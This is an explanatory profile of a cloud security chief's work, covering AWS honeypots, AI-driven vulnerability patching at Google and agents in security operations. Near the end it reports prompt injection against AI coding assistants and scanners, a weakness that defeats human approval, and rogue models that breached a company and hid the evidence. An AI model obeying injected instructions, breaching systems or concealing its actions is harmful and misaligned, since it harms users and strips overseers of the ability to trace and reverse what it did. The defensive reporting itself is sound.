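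However, the OCC's findings were about the bank's planning, auditing and board, not about whoever had configured the firewall. Telling every employee that they are responsible doesn't decide who must fix a known weakness, or by when. Betz partly covered this when he said a security leader's duties included agreeing a standard with the business, reporting how far the company fell short of it, and holding people to it. He also thought a leader should offer ways to solve problems, not just point them out.

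### MadPot and Sonaris

A honeypot is a decoy computer system. Nobody has a legitimate reason to connect to it, so almost any contact is suspicious. AWS's version, MadPot, receives traffic on tens of thousands of internet addresses and imitates customers' accounts and hundreds of services. It records attempted attacks and identifies the known vulnerability each one targets.

Sonaris, which Betz described in an October 2024 post for AWS, uses this information to block attackers. Its origins go back to 2017, when AWS noticed more people scanning for S3 buckets (storage folders) that customers had accidentally made public. Sonaris now analyses more than 200 billion events a minute from AWS's network and combines them with MadPot's findings. If it identifies malicious scanning with enough confidence, it blocks the source automatically. AWS also models normal use to avoid blocking legitimate customers,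 but Betz didn't say how often they are blocked by mistake.

Betz described one case in TechTarget's *AWS CISO details automated cybersecurity tools for customers*. Malware running on MadPot revealed the address from which its operators sent commands, and Sonaris blocked that address across AWS. AWS also added the address to GuardDuty, a monitoring service that runs inside customers' accounts, and GuardDuty alerted a customer with an infected machine. AWS suspected that the hackers worked for a government, so its staff also contacted the customer, which had not known that anyone was targeting it.

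A third system, Mithra, scores domain names and detects an average of 182,000 new malicious ones each day. Some malware generates domain names by formula, and Betz said Mithra could sometimes predict those names months ahead.

AWS has published these figures for Sonaris:

| Measure | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in abuse attempts on protected honeypots, compared with unprotected ones | September 2024 | 83% |
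| Blocked attempts to find public S3 buckets | 12 months | More than 27 billion |
| Blocked attempts to find vulnerable services on EC2 | 12 months | Nearly 2.7 trillion |

The largest figure, 2.7 trillion attempts a year, or about 86,000 a second, is the least informative. Automated scanners can send enormous numbers of requests with little effort, and most of them would have found nothing. The figure shows how much scanning there is, but little about how many break-ins AWS prevented.

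The 83% figure is better evidence, because AWS compared honeypots behind Sonaris's protections with honeypots without them. But it covers one month and counts attempts on decoys, not successful attacks on customers. It may also reflect little of what the most skilled attackers do, since an attacker who recognised the decoys would avoid both groups and leave the result unchanged. AWS acknowledges that attackers know such systems exist, and it keeps changing MadPot's behaviour in response.

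Betz acknowledged these limits. He wrote that Sonaris did not eliminate risk, and told TechTarget that AWS's sensors might not detect an attacker who was already deep inside a customer's systems. In that situation, the customer's own defences mattered most. Thompson's search for misconfigured accounts is the kind of activity Sonaris now looks for, but once she had valid credentials, her requests would have looked much more like the bank's own.

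Betz also shared information with AWS's competitors. In ITPro's *We're all focused on a common enemy*, he said he regularly called his counterparts at other companies to discuss current threats.

### Advice on generative AI

By 2024, customers' executives were frequently asking Betz how to use generative AI without exposing their data. He gave his fullest answer in CRN's *AWS AI-Powered Security To 'Accelerate' Over Next Year*. He advised them first to keep control of the data they used to train or tune a model, and to send it to the model over a private, encrypted connection. They should protect prompts just as carefully, because employees would put clients' details into them. They should then decide whether the model's answers were reliable enough for the job, and filter both its inputs and its outputs.

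He also told them to secure the whole application, because a model is always part of a larger system. The usual controls on who may log in and what each program may read still apply. For example, if a bank builds an assistant that answers questions about accounts, the software around the model should retrieve only the records the user is allowed to see, so that the model can't reveal any others. A filter on the answers is a useful second layer, but it may miss something.

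This was sensible advice for a customer of any cloud company, though Betz attached an AWS product to nearly every part of it. He recommended Bedrock for running models, PrivateLink for the private connection and Guardrails for the filters. He also said that CodeWhisperer, AWS's coding assistant, was the only one he knew of with built-in security scanning, and that some customers' security analysts had used it to build a tool in minutes for work that had taken hours by hand. These claims are closer to advertising than evidence, because he didn't name the customers or provide any measurements.

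Betz was more specific about how AWS itself used generative AI. Its security centres hand incidents from one part of the world to another around the clock, and engineers used to spend time writing notes for the next shift. Generative AI now wrote the summaries, and the incoming engineers looked into the details where needed. Other tools answered product engineers' routine security questions in seconds, while a reply from the security team could take hours or days. Questions the tools couldn't answer went to a person. Betz said his staff had come up with uses like these themselves, without needing his direction.

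AI suits these modest tasks because an engineer can check a summary against the original records. But Betz gave no error rates, and a summary that left out an important detail could mislead the next shift.

In the CRN interview, Betz said he expected AWS's security teams to benefit much more from AI within a year, which is hard to check because AWS published no measure of it. He also thought the way people look for software vulnerabilities "may change dramatically over the next five years". Older tools search code for patterns known to be dangerous, whereas he expected generative AI to do something like reasoning about what the code does, with a person or another program confirming what it found.

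The second prediction came true, probably sooner than forecast. By November 2026, less than three years later, AI had become one of Project Zero's reasons for shortening its disclosure deadline.

### The handover to Amy Herzog

Betz wrote the AWS post inviting customers to re:Inforce 2025, the company's annual security conference, but was no longer CISO when it took place. *Amy Herzog takes on AWS CISO role* (Targett, 2025) reported his successor's appointment on 4 June. In her keynote in Philadelphia later that month, Herzog presented simpler controls for networks and logins, according to IT Brew's *AWS doubles down on IAM and network protection capabilities at re:Inforce* (2025).

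Betz had wanted security teams to become the "Department of Yes". Herzog similarly told the conference that customers with mature security were adopting generative AI faster, according to Cybersecurity Dive. AWS therefore seems to have kept the same approach under its new CISO. No public explanation for Betz's departure has emerged, and it is unclear whether he left to join Google or received the offer afterwards.

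## Defending Google Cloud with AI

Betz had been doing most of the CISO's job for a year before Google Cloud gave him the title in June 2026. According to Poireault, Google Cloud's Office of the CISO reports directly to Betz.

Phil Venables, an earlier CISO, built that office, which mostly helps customers use Google's cloud and AI products securely. Anton Chuvakin, who works there, said in Expert Insights' *Google Cloud’s Anton Chuvakin* that the office was not part of any sales channel. But Betz regularly recommends a Google product, AI Threat Defense, in his advice to customers, so he has an interest in what they conclude.

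AI Threat Defense is a framework and security offering for using AI to find, fix and monitor vulnerabilities. According to *Google: ‘The era of autonomous attacks has arrived’* (Mancini, 2026), the offering combines Google's Gemini and other AI models, tools from the cloud security company Wiz, an automated patching agent called CodeMender, and the expertise of Mandiant, Google's incident response business. In his June post, Betz described the framework's four steps as lessons from protecting Google.

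Betz wrote that a year earlier, a good team would have needed months or years to find thousands of vulnerabilities, and that a team with several AI models could now find as many in hours or even minutes. He didn't say how many flaws Google had found this way, how many were real, or how long the fixes took. His comparison covers only the search for vulnerabilities, the part of the work that AI has most obviously sped up.

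### Prepare

The first step is to reduce the attack surface, meaning everything an outsider can reach. Google then gathers what the search will need, including access to the code, a map of which programs depend on which libraries, and budgets for hardware and AI use. Betz also advises planning the work with product engineers from the start, because they will have to release the fixes.

Suppose an open-source library that decodes images has a flaw. It sets aside memory based on the size listed in the image file, but then copies in all the data the file contains, even if there is more than the memory can hold. An attacker could build a file that overflows the memory and perhaps takes over the program. During preparation, nobody knows about the flaw. The team shuts down an old upload service that few people use, which happens to remove one route to the flaw, and the map shows that 30 other products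 use the library.

Google also labels each component with the model and harness that scanned it, and the issues they found. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, context and checks. Models improve quickly, and when a better one arrives, the team can use the labels to see which code only an older model has scanned.

### Scan and prioritise

Google continuously scans the code of Search, Ads, Android, Chrome and Google Cloud, which includes tens of thousands of software packages. Betz says the best results come from combining an expert in the product, a harness and a model. He ranks them in that order, so a company that can have only two should choose the expert and the harness.

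A model reads the image library's code and flags a possible missing check on the amount of data. Using the harness, it compiles the library and feeds it a specially made image, which crashes the program. A second model repeats the test to rule out a false alarm. The expert knows that one of the 30 products decodes pictures uploaded by strangers, while another only handles Google's own artwork. The team records how severe the flaw is and, separately, how confident it is that the flaw is real.

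Betz offers no comparative figures for his ranking. A fair test would give the same code to strong and weak versions of each element, at equal cost, and count the confirmed flaws and false alarms. Anthropic provides some outside support for taking the harness seriously. It expects the most dangerous attackers to be increasingly distinguished by the software they build around a model, since many others will be asking models for the same techniques. But this forecast is about attackers, and it doesn't rank the harness above the model. Google's commercial interests don't settle the ranking either, because it sells all three elements.

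Betz told Poireault that his teams use several models because they have different strengths, because even the same model sometimes gives different answers to the same problem, and because keeping up with any one of them is hard when the field changes so fast. The teams use Google's own models and others, and Google takes part in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. But two models can make the same mistake, so their agreement that a flaw exists is weaker evidence than a working demonstration of it.

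Betz recommends first fixing flaws in foundational code, which has the largest blast radius. This is the reverse of how engineers usually release changes, starting where a mistake would do the least harm and expanding from there. An attacker would gain the most from a flaw in foundational code, and one repair there protects many products. Fixing a library used by 30 products protects all of them, but a bad repair can break them all.

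### Remediate

Google prioritized code that outsiders can reach and that could cause widespread damage if compromised. Betz's examples are BoringSSL, which encrypts connections, and gVisor, which isolates programs that share a machine. He found that models produced faster and more trustworthy fixes when they had context about the system.

In the hypothetical case, an AI agent adds the missing size check and tests it on ordinary images. An engineer reviews the change, and Google releases it to a few servers before the rest. If the check rejects some valid photographs, the team can reverse the change. The fix has a target date so that the finding doesn't sit in a queue.

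For open-source software, Betz has a longer-term plan that he calls "refresh, remove, and rewrite":

- **Refresh** applies to foundational code. Google keeps the software and repairs its flaws.
- **Remove** applies to peripheral code. If a product uses the image library only to read a picture's dimensions, Google can replace it with a few lines of its own.
- **Rewrite** applies to important code in between. AI helps translate it into a memory-safe language, which prevents whole classes of error, including the overflow in this example.

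The second and third options have drawbacks that Betz doesn't discuss. Google has to maintain its replacements without the outsiders who would have noticed mistakes in a shared library. A translation may also introduce new errors, and a memory-safe language doesn't prevent excessive permissions like those in the Capital One theft.

### Monitor

After the release, AI agents check that the fix works on the machines that received it. An inventory of Google's systems might reveal a 31st product with its own forgotten copy of the image library. Google also watches for parts of its code where flaws cluster and for signs that the volume of changes is straining its systems. It feeds important libraries into Gemini to help the model recognise dangerous patterns. Staff also use AI tools to attack Google's core infrastructure to test it.

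Betz said that Google holds itself to its patching targets, but he didn't say what they are or how often its teams meet them. Google's Android and Pixel products accounted for five of the six overdue reports on Project Zero's tracker. Betz said Google continuously scans Android, among other software, although he isn't responsible for Android. Five reports are a small part of Google's workload, but they show that even a company with these tools can take more than 90 days to fix a flaw it knows about.

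### How fast the attackers are

In his November interview with Zorz, Betz argued that attackers now move too fast for the old way of defending a network, in which staff pieced together records from eight different screens and approved every defensive action. He said attackers now compress six months of reconnaissance into hours and spread through a network in minutes, so human reaction time is "no longer a viable baseline".

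Google's threat reports give this some support. In May 2026, Google announced the first zero-day exploit that it believed an attacker had developed with AI. Mandiant (2026) describes it as a script for bypassing two-factor authentication in a popular open-source administration tool. A criminal planned to use it on a large scale, and Google thinks finding the exploit may have prevented that. In September, CyberInsider reported Google's finding that another criminal had used a group of AI agents to build and launch a large credential theft in under six hours.

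Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published on 16 November 2026, announced that such activity had crossed "a significant threshold". Mancini explains that AI models now carry out several stages of an attack, but with at least one human operator involved. Google says attackers have systems that complete some stages without human help, scanning software updates, working out which flaw each one fixed and building an attack on it.

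John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, said these attacks exploited unfixed problems faster and on a larger scale, but used no groundbreaking methods. This is a good argument for Betz's patching programme, but companies already had reason to patch quickly. Mandiant found that exploited vulnerabilities were the most common way into a network for the sixth year in a row, a run that began well before attackers had AI agents.

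Betz also told Zorz that state-sponsored spies often avoid fast automation because it sets off alarms and they want to stay hidden for a long time. A defence designed only for speed could miss them.

Google sells a remedy for the threat it describes, so evidence from other sources is useful. Anthropic says it disrupted an espionage campaign in November 2025 in which software built around an AI model let attackers chain together stages of an attack autonomously. The case supports Betz's account of how attacks are changing, but Anthropic also sells AI, and one campaign doesn't show whether human defenders generally react too slowly or whether Betz's agents would do better.

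### Analysts and the 60-second rule

Betz expects AI agents to take over most of the routine work in a security operations centre, the team that watches for attacks. Today, a junior analyst who gets an alert about a login from an unfamiliar country may spend an hour finding out whether the employee is travelling. Under Betz's plan, an agent would check the travel records, the device and the account's recent activity, then give the analyst its conclusion. By then, it might also have disconnected the laptop.

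Betz says this changes where junior analysts start but doesn't replace them. They would check the agents' actions, help decide how much risk to accept, and test how the agents behave under attack. He told Zorz that a person should be able to understand any defensive decision in 60 seconds and reverse it in 30.

Jon Ramsey, also of Google Cloud, goes further than Betz, predicting in Witts (2026), *Google Cloud: The SOC of the Future Will Have Humans Supporting Agents*, that people will step in only when the system meets something it has never seen. This would make the training problem worse, because people would handle only the hardest cases. Betz's version at least gives beginners ordinary decisions to examine. But an analyst who has never investigated an alert may not notice what an agent left out, and deciding how much risk to accept is usually a job for experienced staff. Betz has not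 yet offered evidence that people learn the work this way.

His 60-second rule also appears to conflict with his claim that people react too slowly. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Mandiant, reported that defenders may have as little as 22 seconds to respond to an attack. In an attack that fast, an analyst who took the full minute would be too late. The rule makes sense only if the agent acts first and the person checks afterwards.

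In June, however, Betz described "constant autonomous patching with human review". A reviewer can take an hour over a patch if nobody is attacking the flaw yet. Both positions can be right, since one concerns an attack in progress and the other mostly concerns work done beforehand. They come closer to conflict once a fix is public, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. Google can install a fix on its own servers before publishing it, but its customers often can't install it until it is public.

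The volume of decisions is a harder problem. If agents make 1,000 decisions a day and each takes a minute to understand, checking them all takes almost 17 hours, so people will have to check a selection. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Google Cloud already does something similar with new products, with agents reviewing every launch and sending those with signs of higher risk to a person. This saves time but relies on the agents to recognise which cases they are likely to get wrong.

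Agents can also be deceived. Mandiant reports that a group called UNC6780 manipulated AI coding assistants and AI security scanners through prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that a model reads. In another case, an AI assistant on a developer's computer recommended a software package that an attacker had poisoned. The developer's session then helped spread a worm through about 100 of the company's code repositories. Human approval, the usual safeguard, is not always enough. The newsletter that carried Betz's July post also promoted research by Wiz on GhostApproval, a weakness in AI coding assistants that it said defeats this safeguard.

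These cases help explain why Betz's main concern, according to Zorz, is being able to trace, audit and reverse every action an agent takes. Google Cloud advises giving each agent its own identity, so that every action can be traced to one agent, and only the permissions it needs, for the shortest time possible. Without a separate identity, an agent working through an employee's account may look like the employee in the records. Tracing an action doesn't always make it reversible, however. A company can reconnect a laptop in 30 seconds, but it can't recover the sales it lost while an agent had its website offline.

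### Questions for boards

For directors who can only think to ask about the size of the security budget, Betz and Alicja Cade, a senior director in his office, suggested some alternatives in July 2026:

| Subject | What directors should ask | What they should expect |
|---|---|---|
| Business | How will new security investment help the company deliver products faster? | Shorter time to market |
| Fixing flaws | How is the company managing risk when both sides use AI? | A falling average time to fix flaws |
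| Tools | Is the company moving to one security platform or keeping many separate tools? | Scanning, ranking and fixing in one process |
| Priorities | How does knowledge of the business reduce false alarms? | Priority for flaws that attackers can reach |
| AI safety and policy | How does the company secure its own AI and detect unapproved use? | Oversight of running AI and limits on data leaving the company |

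The second and fourth questions are the most useful, because directors can follow the answers over time. But a team can lower its average time to fix flaws by fixing many easy ones quickly and leaving a few dangerous ones open. Directors would learn more if they also asked about the oldest serious flaw that outsiders can reach.

The question about tools is a leading one, since Google Cloud sells a platform. A single platform may close gaps between products, but if it fails, the damage spreads further. Google Cloud advertises that Morgan Stanley cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9% after combining its security tools with Google's and Wiz's. That would be an impressive improvement, but the figure comes from one customer that Google chose to feature. It also measures detection, while Betz and Cade told boards to watch how quickly companies fix problems.

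### Misalignment, catastrophic risk and regulation

In his June and July posts, Betz treats AI as a weapon for attackers, a tool for defenders and something companies have to secure. Under "AI safety and policy", he and Cade cover employees' use of unapproved AI tools, the protection of company data and compliance with existing rules. He doesn't discuss misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend, or the possibility that AI could cause a catastrophe, and he takes no position on how governments should regulate AI. He may have addressed these subjects elsewhere, so their absence here doesn't mean that he has no view or isn't worried.

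Mancini reports that in July 2026 rogue OpenAI models breached the technology start-up Hugging Face and hid the evidence. Betz's demand for traceable and reversible actions would help against such an agent, whether a criminal directed it or it acted on its own, but a company would have to keep the records where the agent couldn't alter them.
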